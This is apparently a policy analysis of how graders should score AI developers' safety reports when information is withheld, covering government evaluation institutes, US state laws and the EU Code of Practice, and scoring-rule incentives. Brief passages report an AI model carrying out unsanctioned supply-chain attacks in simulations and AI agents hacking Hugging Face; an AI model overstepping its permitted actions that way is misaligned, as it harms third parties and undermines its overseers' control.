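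CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is an extreme example. Z.ai published no benchmark results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards, but CAISI tested all three. The public now knows a good deal about the model from CAISI's tests, but Z.ai's completeness score shouldn't rise, because Z.ai didn't report those results.

### Arguments for giving credit

The most attractive argument for credit is that institutes employ people who can understand the evidence. A biosecurity specialist with the full prompts can judge the virology test better than thousands of laypeople can from a summary. An expert can also notice when a developer has chosen flattering tests. V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looked roughly level with the best US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. It lagged behind them on a set of tests that CAISI ran and had committed to in advance.

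An institute can also pass on what it learns. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told a committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help direct its work.

This argument depends on whether experts have the time and resources to read what they receive. The US center, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had conducted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether a specialist spent a week on a document sent there or no time at all. The argument therefore supports credit for an attestation, which shows that someone read the material, but not for sending the material alone. The DeepSeek comparison helped the public only because CAISI published it.

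Private disclosure also keeps hazardous details contained, but that justifies withholding only those details. AISI published the alarming conclusion of its Zero Energy test, so a developer can hardly claim that keeping test prompts private requires keeping the score private too.

Government institutes are not perfectly secure either. On October 1, 2026, AISI announced that it had tightened the security of its frontier tests but still had work to do. Developers therefore have a reason to share only what an evaluator needs and to ask how the evaluator will protect it.

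There is limited evidence that developers need credit to keep cooperating with government institutes. Supporters can also argue that credit rewards cooperation, because testing is voluntary and a developer that gets nothing for sharing its results might stop. But developers took part in dozens of evaluations without needing completeness points, and Google didn't name AISI in its report when it could have. Developers have other reasons to cooperate, such as free expert advice on their safeguards and good relations with governments.

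Sharing internal results with a government institute may be different from giving it access to a model, because sharing results exposes more secrets and brings the developer less in return. Graders who want to encourage this sharing can give credit for it under safety practices instead.

### Arguments against giving credit

The main objection is that the public can't check the developer's claim. This seems decisive if the claim is unconfirmed. The British government won't comment on individual models and the American rules are secret, so a developer could exaggerate with little risk of being publicly contradicted. Giving credit for unconfirmed claims would favour the developers most willing to exaggerate.

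Giving no credit is hard on an honest developer if the institute refuses to comment publicly. The British government cites commercial as well as security sensitivities, and a developer can waive its own commercial objections. It could also agree on a two-sentence public statement with the institute before handing over the documents. If the institute refuses, the developer can say so in its report, and a grader should then record the claim as unconfirmed, not false. A developer that still wants the points can ask another qualified evaluator to read the material.

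Critics also point out that an institute has no duty to act on what it reads. In an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said AISI's job is to build evidence, inform the government and suggest mitigations. In January, an MP had asked what powers the government had over a model that posed a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. In his reply, also on Parallel Parliament, Narayan pointed to sectoral laws such as the Procurement Act, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. Losing those contracts wouldn't stop a company from selling the model to everyone else.

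This is a good reason not to treat "shared with AISI" as a sign that a model is safe. It's a weaker reason to refuse completeness credit, because ordinary readers of a safety report can't stop a release either. But they can respond in many other ways. After AISI published its December findings, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin. A company that runs its own network could act on that advice the same day, but only because the findings were public.

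A more serious worry is that an institute, like METR, relies on developers' goodwill and may soften its criticism to keep its access. So far, the British evidence is mildly reassuring. On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By December, AISI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't withdrawn its access. But other developers might react differently, and outsiders can't see any criticism that AISI decided not to publish.

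In the United States, the government has restricted the institute's publications more visibly than any developer has. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could mute the institute's findings in deference to the industry, while others think closer ties could bring it more prominence and money. A grader can't assume that an institute that published last year will publish next year, so credit should depend on an existing statement rather than the institute's reputation.

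Britain may eventually rely less on voluntary testing. Narayan has defended the voluntary approach but declined to rule out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a September letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Compulsory testing would secure the institute's access, but it wouldn't produce public attestations unless the law also required them. The same is true of legally required confidential filings.

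Developers don't have equal access to the institutes. CAISI has agreements with five large US-based developers, but it tested Z.ai's model by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. A Chinese company would probably hesitate to send its most sensitive biology results to a US government body, and might face trouble at home if it did. Budd's letter praises CAISI for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", which gives Chinese developers little encouragement to share results. Smaller developers in friendly countries may also struggle to get an institute's attention.

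A rubric that accepted only the British and American institutes would partly measure where a company is based. STREAM avoids most of this problem by accepting any independent third party. A developer in Beijing or Paris could have a university biosecurity group read its prompts. A grader should give that group's statement the same credit as an institute's if the statement is equally specific and the group is equally qualified and independent. Finding such a group may still be harder in some countries, so a grader comparing developers from different countries should publish scores with and without credit for private disclosure.

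## What do laws let developers keep out of public reports?

Developers can mostly choose what to share with a government institute, but some laws now require them to publish certain safety information and file more with the state confidentially. The same laws permit redactions, so a grader has to decide whether to count lawful redactions as gaps.

Three US states have passed closely related laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law also takes effect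 in January 2027, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which has a Safety and Security chapter for the most capable models. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code applies only to companies that sign it, though other developers must still show that they comply with the Act.

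### What the public gets

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that releases one must publish a transparency report with seven basic items, none of which is a safety result: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

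Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers can put all this information in an ordinary model report.

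A large developer that ran the invented virology test might publish this: "We tested the model's knowledge of virology. It stayed below our danger threshold. No outside evaluator took part." Those sentences arguably count as summaries of the assessment, the result and the role of outsiders, because the laws don't define how detailed a summary must be. A STREAM grader would give them almost no points, since they contain no score, human baseline, sample question or description of how the model was prompted.

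Under the EU Code, a developer publishes a summarised version of its model report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
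| Safety results for the public | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries, in machine-readable form | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer describe a redaction? | Yes, its character and justification, as far as the reason for it allows | Same as California | Same as California | No |
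| What goes to the state in confidence | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | The full model report; incident reports |
| Who routinely sees the unredacted text | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | An independent auditor, every year | The European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

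### When a developer may redact

The redaction rules in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, so a developer that could protect a secret by removing one number would struggle to justify removing the whole paragraph.

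The developer must also describe the redaction's "character and justification" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. "[REDACTED]" alone describes neither, and "[Redacted: trade secret]" gives the justification but not the kind of information removed. However, the developer only has to describe a redaction as far as the concerns behind it allow, so the description can be vaguer if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

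A note such as "[Biology results removed for public safety]" might pass as a description of a redaction, because it gives the type of content and the reason. The redaction itself would probably still be unlawful for a large developer, which has to summarise its results and could have published the score without creating a hazard. But the laws don't assign anyone to check each redaction before publication, whereas the European Medicines Agency does this for clinical reports.

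Trade secrecy is the broadest ground for withholding information. American states generally treat information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Elicitation methods and the size of a training run could easily qualify. So could a private question set, even though the laws don't list test contamination as a reason to withhold one. The EU Code's term, "sensitive commercial information", looks broader still. None of these rules lets a developer withhold a result just because it is embarrassing, but an embarrassing result can also be a commercial secret.

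A larger gap is that the redaction rules cover only what a developer removes from a document, so a developer can avoid them by writing less. The developer that published the three-sentence summary removed nothing, so it has no redaction to describe and no unredacted version to keep. If it had published two pages on the test and blacked out a line, both duties would apply.

### What goes to the state

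Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the state office has to agree to it.

An amendment to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules and had developers send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services instead, according to a California Legislature analysis. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

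These filings are irrelevant to most items on a rubric. They cover models that a company's own staff use, so a developer that withholds the prompts from its virology test of a public model can't claim that the state has those prompts. The filings are also summaries, and Delaney and colleagues observe that developers have considerable discretion over what to include. A regulator could therefore receive one every quarter without seeing any test questions.

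It also isn't certain that anyone will study the internal-use summaries closely. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but doesn't require it to review the summaries. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the final RAISE Act, has the same gap, although it lets the state office pass the summaries to other government bodies. Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That could let more experts read the summaries, but it wouldn't give the public any information.

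The EU arrangement is much more relevant to a grader because it is the only one of the four systems in which a government routinely receives the detailed case behind a released model's public summary. Signatories give the AI Office their full model report, including descriptions of all their security measures and of how they have used the model to develop or oversee other models.

### Illinois's auditors

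Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped its audit requirement.

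From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor who found that a redaction was unnecessary, or that the developer had described it misleadingly, would have grounds to report a deviation. The audit would be the first compulsory check on redactions in the United States by an outsider who has read the hidden text.

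The law requires the auditor to assess whether the developer "substantially complied", not whether the hidden text supports the developer's conclusions. A developer could therefore pass the audit after redacting material information, if the redaction properly protects a trade secret. The developer can also redact the audit report before publishing it, and the state receives the same redacted copy. An auditor's statement should therefore earn credit for a withheld item only if it meets the same conditions as any other attestation, including that the auditor is free to say whether redactions affected its conclusions, which the law doesn't guarantee.

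### Is a compulsory filing better evidence than voluntary sharing?

A filing that the law requires is stronger evidence than voluntary sharing, mainly because the developer has less choice. A company that must file every quarter can't legally share results after a good test and stop after a bad one, as it could if sharing were voluntary.

All three state laws also ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the ban isn't limited to public documents. This makes a confidential filing a little more like the apple-box example, where sellers can't lie.

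The fines deter less than they seem to. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum fine is less than that, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, about a week's revenue for the $500 million company. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one must describe its redactions but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

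The risk of exposure is probably a stronger deterrent. California and Illinois bar developers from punishing employees who assess serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. A developer there that redacts a bad result as a trade secret must also keep the unredacted version for five years, and that version would be useful evidence in court. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState, so a false filing there may be harder to discover.

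A ban on lying doesn't ensure that an honest filing is correct. A statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban also does little about weak evidence, which was METR's main complaint about Anthropic's employee survey, even though METR agreed with the conclusion the survey was used to support.

The ban also makes precise voluntary claims of private disclosure more believable than they were before 2026. If a developer covered by SB 53 falsely announced that a government institute had read its biology results, that could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could sue even if the institute refused to comment publicly. A claim like "We worked with the institute" is no more believable than before, because it is too vague to be clearly false.

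### What outsiders can confirm

A grader can't obtain a confidential filing through a public records request. From 2027, California will publish annual figures on serious incidents, but it will anonymise and combine them, so a grader won't be able to match an incident to a company.

Illinois will make more information public. Its law requires the state to publish a list of large developers that have filed their disclosure statements. The statements give basic details such as names, addresses and owners, so a listing shows only that a company has registered. The annual audits should be more useful, because the duty to send internal-use summaries is in the section that auditors must check. From 2028, a published audit could confirm that a developer sent its summaries to the state, and the developer would struggle to find a lawful reason to redact that confirmation.

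The public records exemptions bind the state, not the developer, so a developer that wants credit for its filing can publish it, with redactions if necessary, or ask an outside evaluator to read it and describe its contents. If the developer does neither, a grader should record that the law required a filing and give no points for the content.

### Redactions and enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws aren't yet in force, so no developer can have broken their disclosure rules. On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate state office has opened registration for large developers.

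Anthropic's risk reports are the best examples of redacted reports published while SB 53 was in force, but it isn't clear that the law's redaction rule applies to them. The rule covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and SB 53 requires summaries, not 100-page reports. A company that publishes far more than it has to may be free to redact the extra material however it likes, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply.

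The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives reasons for its redactions in footnotes, which is roughly what SB 53 requires. But SB 53 has no separate ground for commercial sensitivity. METR considered one redacted passage commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and a developer relying on the law to withhold it would have to show that it was a trade secret. The entry "[Appendix redacted]" in the February 2026 risk report would not meet the law's requirement to describe redactions, unless Anthropic explained the redaction elsewhere or couldn't safely say more.

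### Should a lawful redaction count as complete?

Some people think graders shouldn't demand more than legislators did. Legislators heard from companies, researchers and the public before deciding which secrets to protect, and they answer to voters. A private grader has no such mandate and usually can't read the hidden text. Developers also need to know the rules, and one that follows the law carefully may reasonably resent losing points for it. If it published something hazardous to avoid losing points, the grader would have undermined a protection the legislature intended.

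That last concern is serious. It justifies letting developers earn the points without publishing hazardous information, for example with a summary and an attestation, but not giving them full marks for leaving the item blank.

The wording of the laws is another reason not to treat them as the whole standard. SB 53 and SB 315 both state that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. The legislators evidently expected some developers to do more than the minimum, and a completeness score is one way to show which ones did.

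Counting every lawful report as complete would also produce absurd scores. A developer with $400 million in revenue could release a model above the computing threshold and publish only the seven basic items. Its report would be lawful but contain no safety results, and it would get the same score as a 200-page system card.

The case for stricter grading is strongest for trade secrets, because they can include the evidence that a safety conclusion depends on. Even if a court found Anthropic's redaction of its compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 lawful, readers still couldn't check the safety argument that the estimate supported.

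A grader should therefore judge legality and completeness separately. A lawful redaction shouldn't count as misconduct, and a description of the redaction that meets the law gives the grader something to assess. But the item is complete only if readers have the information, or a summary and a specific attestation from someone who read what was withheld.

If a law *forbids* publication, as it may with classified test results, the developer has no choice, and deducting points would only penalise it for testing something sensitive. If the developer names the law and publishes whatever the law allows, the grader could leave the item out of the score and list it separately as legally barred. A developer that writes only "withheld for legal reasons" shouldn't get this treatment, because readers can't check the claim without knowing which law applies.

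## How do scoring rules reward or punish withholding?

Developers can read a scoring rule before they write their next report, so the rule can change what they publish and which tests they run. A rule that ranks finished reports sensibly may still reward the wrong behaviour once developers adapt to it.

An example with illustrative numbers makes this easier to see. A rubric has 20 criteria, each worth one point, and a grader receives two reports:

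- **Report A.** The developer publishes what 14 criteria ask for and is silent on the other six.
- **Report B.** The developer publishes 12 items and withholds eight. An independent reviewer has read four of the eight and published a credible attestation. The developer marks two more as redactions, with a reason for each, and says it gave the last two to a government institute, which hasn't confirmed this.

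### Six ways to score the same two reports

| Scoring rule | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Public content only | 70% | 60% |
| Full credit for any stated reason | 70% | 100% |
| Credit for withheld items only with an attestation | 70% | 80% |
| Graded credit for withheld items | 70% | 82.5% |
| Dropping acknowledged withheld items from the total | 70% | 100% |
| Reporting a range | 70% | 60% to 100%, or 80% to 100% once attested items count |

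The graded rule gives 0.75 points for an attested item, 0.5 for a redaction with a reason and 0.25 for an unconfirmed claim. Report B therefore scores 12 + 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 16.5 out of 20. If the grader instead drops the eight withheld items from the total, report B scores 12 out of 12.

Report A gets 70% under every rule because none of them gives credit for silence. Report B's score ranges from 60% to 100% for the same text, so either score alone tells a reader more about the grader's rule than about the report.

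Report B is probably somewhat better. Outsiders have checked or can check 16 of its items, compared with 14 in report A, and readers know that the other four exist. A score of 80% seems about right, and 100% is clearly too high, because nobody outside the company has confirmed anything about those four items.

But the developers will change their reports. The next table shows how many percentage points each would gain or lose from a change that a self-interested company might consider.

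| Scoring rule | A labels its six gaps "withheld for public safety" | B publishes its four attested items | B withdraws six published items and has a reviewer attest to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public content only | 0 | +20 | −30 |
| Any stated reason | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Attestation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded credit | +15 | +5 | −7.5 |
| Dropping withheld items | +30 | 0 | 0 |

### Publishing hazards and avoiding tests

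If only public content counts, developer B gains 20 points by publishing the four items its reviewer has read. That is a good result if the items are sample sizes and human baselines, but the developer would get the same credit for publishing a laboratory protocol for making a virus more dangerous.

One criterion in the Transparency Index could put pressure on companies to publish hazardous material. According to Wan and colleagues, a company earns a point for reproducible risk tests only if it releases the code and prompts, which for a bioweapons test could include dangerous questions. Only IBM earned the point in 2025, and its published risk results cover harms such as deception, discrimination and leaks of personal data, which are much safer to test in public. The other 12 companies evidently didn't think the point was worth releasing this material, whether because of hazards, cost or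 commercial secrecy.

A developer can also protect its score by not running tests for dangerous capabilities at all. Suppose all eight of developer B's withheld items come from a single biology test, and the rubric counts only the criteria for tests that a developer reports, as STREAM does. If B skipped the test, it would earn 12 of 12 points, raising its score from 60% to 100%. If the rubric required the test, B would score 60% with or without running it, and would save money by skipping it.

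This is arguably worse than a redacted result, because if nobody runs the test, even the developer gets no warning. Graders can reduce the problem by giving separate points for running the test and for publishing its overall score, which is rarely hazardous. Developer B would then earn some points for the test even if it had to keep the questions private.

### Calling everything a hazard

Under the any-reason rule, developer A can raise its score from 70% to 100% by adding the same sentence six times. It doesn't have to publish anything else, and nobody checks whether the sentence is true.

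Companies already make statements that would earn credit if a scoring rule rewarded them for acknowledging what they withhold. In its report for the 2025 Transparency Index, Anthropic uses one stock sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect its competitive position. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't disclose information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. The index gave no general credit for such statements, but it's easy to estimate roughly how the scores would have changed if it had.

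| Company | Actual score in 2025 | Approximate score with full credit for acknowledged gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 73 |
| Google | 41 | 71 |
| Amazon | 39 | 72 |

All three would have scored about as well as Writer, a business software company that got 72 by disclosing far more. Amazon would also have overtaken Google, although Google often gave better explanations. Google argued, for example, that details of its training data could help attackers poison it, and that computing figures could help outsiders reverse-engineer its models. A grader can assess arguments like these, but companies have no reason to write them if a stock sentence earns the same credit.

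Under Wan and colleagues' rules, a developer can earn a point without disclosing the information if it says that it lacks the information and names the outside company that has it. It can usually also earn the point by clearly describing a contract that forbids disclosure. This is fair to a developer whose cloud provider won't reveal energy use. However, companies negotiate their own contracts, so the exception makes a confidentiality clause slightly more attractive. A grader who applied the same exception to safety tests could reward a developer for making its outside testers promise to say nothing.

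Dropping withheld items from the total is almost as generous, although it looks more neutral because the developer gets no points for them. Developer A has 14 points out of 20, or 70%. If it published one of its six missing items, it would have 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it only acknowledged withholding that item, it would have 14 out of 19, or about 74%. Acknowledging the item would therefore raise its score nearly three quarters as much as publishing it. In the extreme case, a developer could publish one item, acknowledge withholding the other 19 and score 100%.

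*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that several companies wanted the graders to mark some indicators "Not Applicable" because of their business models, but the index's yes-or-no scoring didn't allow it. A grader who drops items, such as those a law bars from publication, should give the number dropped beside the score. For example, the grader could write "100% of 12 criteria, with eight dropped", since "100%" alone is much easier to misread.

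### Moving content to private channels

The attestation rule has zeros in all three columns of the table. Developer A gains nothing by calling its gaps hazardous, and developer B has no reason to publish dangerous details. Both are improvements on the other rules.

The zero in the last column is a problem, though, because Developer B could take six items that anyone can now read, show them only to a reviewer and keep its score of 80%. If one were an embarrassing but harmless failure rate, the developer would avoid bad publicity and the reviewer would honestly confirm that the figure exists, but the public could no longer see it. Requiring the developer to first publish a summary and everything that isn't sensitive would prevent this.

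This rule also gives developer B no credit for marking and explaining its two redactions. They score the same as developer A's silence, so a developer that cares only about points has no reason to mark its redactions. Readers would then lose useful information about where to be careful. A little credit for marking redactions would help, as long as it's much less than the credit for an attestation.

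Graded credit is meant to do all of this at once, and its incentives mostly point the right way. Publishing earns more than an attestation, which earns more than a stated reason, which earns more than silence. But the weights in this example give too much credit for unsupported reasons. If developer A labels its six gaps with a stock phrase, it gets 17 points out of 20, or 85%, which is more than report B's 82.5%. Those six labels would earn as much credit as four items that a reviewer has read.

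Lower weights fix this. If the grader gives 0.1 for a redaction with a reason and nothing for an unconfirmed claim, report B gets 76% and the relabelled report A gets 73%. These weights aren't precise measurements, so a grader should try several plausible sets. If two reports swap ranks when a weight changes slightly, the grader shouldn't claim that one is more complete.

A grader who gives a range doesn't have to choose weights. Report B's range of 60% to 100% shows that 40% of its items are in dispute. Report A's 70% falls inside that range, so the grader can't rank the two reports. If the grader counts the four attested items, report B's range narrows to 80% to 100%, and it ranks above report A however the grader treats the other four.

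A range's effect on developers depends on which end people quote. Developer B's press release will presumably say "up to 100%", which creates the same incentives as giving credit for any reason. A critic will say 60%, which creates the same incentives as counting only public content. Developer A could also extend its range to 70–100% by labelling its gaps. The grader can limit these effects by putting the lower figure in the headline and listing the items by type: 12 public, four attested, two redacted with reasons and two unconfirmed.

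### When a false claim pays

Developer B's two unconfirmed claims could be lies. Whether a lie improves a developer's expected score depends on three numbers:

- *c*, the credit for the claim
- *p*, the chance that someone checks the claim and exposes it as false
- *L*, the penalty for a false claim, on top of losing the credit

Suppose the developer would otherwise get nothing for the item. The false claim earns *c* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*. It pays if

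(1 − *p*)*c* > *pL*.

A developer that lies breaks even when *p* = *c*/(*c* + *L*), where *p* is the chance of exposure, *c* is the credit for the claim and *L* is the penalty. If the claim is worth half a point and the penalty is one point, the break-even chance is 0.5/1.5, or one third. A developer that cared only about its score would lie if it thought the chance of exposure was below one third.

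| Credit (*c*) | Penalty (*L*) | Chance of exposure needed to deter a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | More than 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | More than 33% |
| 1 | 1 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | More than 11% |

One in three is a hard target to meet for claims about government institutes. The British government won't comment on which models it tests, so the chance that it will contradict a developer is probably tiny. If the chance is 1%, the penalty for a false half-point claim must exceed 49.5 points for lying to lower the developer's expected score, but the whole rubric in this example is worth only 20 points.

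Very large penalties also put honest developers at risk, since an institute might lose a file or give a grader the wrong answer. If a lie has a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty has to exceed 9.5 points to deter a false half-point claim. If checks also wrongly judge 1% of true claims to be false, a 9.5-point penalty reduces the expected value of an honest half-point claim from 0.5 to 0.4. An honest developer that can't prove its case may decide to say nothing.

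Penalizing a developer's false claims together deters them better than a huge penalty for each one. Suppose a developer makes six false claims worth half a point each, and each has a 20% chance of exposure. With separate one-point penalties, the developer expects to gain 1.2 points. If exposing any one claim cancels the credit for all six and deducts a point for each, the developer avoids exposure only about 26% of the time and expects to lose about 3.6 points. This assumes that the checks are independent. If all six claims concern one institute that stays silent, the chance of catching any of them may still be close to zero.

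The calculation leaves out some consequences, such as lawsuits and angry employees, which add to *L*. It also doesn't cover vague claims, because checks can't expose them as false.

Graders can avoid the problem by setting *c* to zero until the recipient confirms what it read. A false claim then earns nothing, even if nobody checks it. An honest developer whose recipient won't confirm loses a little credit. Under the original graded rule, report B's two unconfirmed claims are worth 2.5 percentage points together.

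### Do developers respond to grades?

These incentives matter only if developers care about their scores. The best evidence that they do comes from the Transparency Index, whose average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. In the 2024 edition, developers newly disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

This effect seems large for a grade with no legal force, and it may have come more from the researchers' direct requests to developers for reports, which began in 2024, than from the prospect of a score.

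Bommasani and colleagues borrowed a comparison from an older study of face recognition, in which auditors found that three companies' systems worked much better for some demographic groups than others. A year later, those three systems had improved considerably, but two systems that the first audit hadn't covered had gaps as large as the original ones. This suggests that the audit prompted the improvements.

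The Transparency Index doesn't show the same pattern. The six developers that joined in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight graded before, so previous grading doesn't seem to have made much difference. The comparison is rough, because four of the six newcomers had released their models' weights, and developers that do so tend to score higher. The newcomers could also have read the 2023 rubric. Still, the result fits the idea that developers disclosed more mainly because they were asked for a report.

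The 2025 edition provides cleaner evidence from within a single round of grading. After the researchers sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for 18.9 indicators on average, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. The rubric and the models stayed the same, so they can't explain the rise. Some of the rise came from companies clarifying information that was already public, and a little came from the researchers making their scoring more consistent.

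Companies also copied the researchers' format. The 2025 reporting template included example answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the examples' formatting. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Graders should therefore write examples carefully, since companies may copy a vague redaction from an example into dozens of reports.

Developers had other reasons to take part. Some told Bommasani and colleagues that customers wanted to know how transparent their products were, and the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses. The researchers say it is "notoriously difficult" to attribute changes in corporate behaviour to an index, but they cite Lauren Kogen's study of a different index, which ranks technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and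 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had a clear influence.

### Why the average fell

The Transparency Index average then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding). Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents this as a significant decline, while noting that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. Some were also stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

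The set of companies also changed. Four were graded for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies graded in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, so about two thirds of the headline drop came from the change in companies. Mistral fell by 37 points. The other eight fell by only about two points on average, although IBM and Writer made big gains and Meta fell by 29 points.

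Some companies did become less transparent. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. A stricter rubric can't explain why a company would stop naming its computing provider, and an information hazard seems unlikely to explain it either.

Companies can also respond to a grader by declining to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. Such businesses, however, took the top three places. Another company said its team was too busy. The tougher criteria may have put some companies off, but the researchers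 also contacted more companies in 2025, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. If they are right, a company in the middle has little reason to seek an extra point, unlike one near the bottom. Small changes to the credit for attestations may then have little influence on the developers whose models are most dangerous.

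The AI Safety Index has had a steadier response. Five of eight companies answered its survey for the winter 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025). Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, calls their participation "a win for transparency". In summer 2026, five of nine answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

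Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Tegmark may well know, but he has an obvious interest in saying so and didn't name a company that had changed a practice. Mistral, which got the lowest overall grade and apparently chose not to answer the survey questions, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights.

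Answering the survey didn't visibly improve every company's grade. Z.ai answered it and got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. The survey is one of ten indicators in that domain. xAI's overall rank fell from fourth to seventh in the edition whose survey it skipped, but its poor record in other areas could explain the drop.

### How much this says about hazardous content

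Very little of this evidence concerns information that could hurt anyone. The new disclosures in 2024 were mostly about labour, computing power and usage policies. Writer revealed that it had trained its models on 1,024 chips for 74 days, and Aleph Alpha revealed that all of its data workers were in Germany. OpenAI disclosed new information on only one indicator, which was about detecting AI-generated content. A company that will publish its carbon emissions to gain a point won't necessarily publish a dangerous protocol, because the possible consequences are much worse.

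The survey is no better as evidence, since the institute asks companies not to include anything confidential. A company that doesn't respond may be hiding something, or it may just dislike the institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. A grader can't tell from four missing surveys whether any company withheld a hazardous result.

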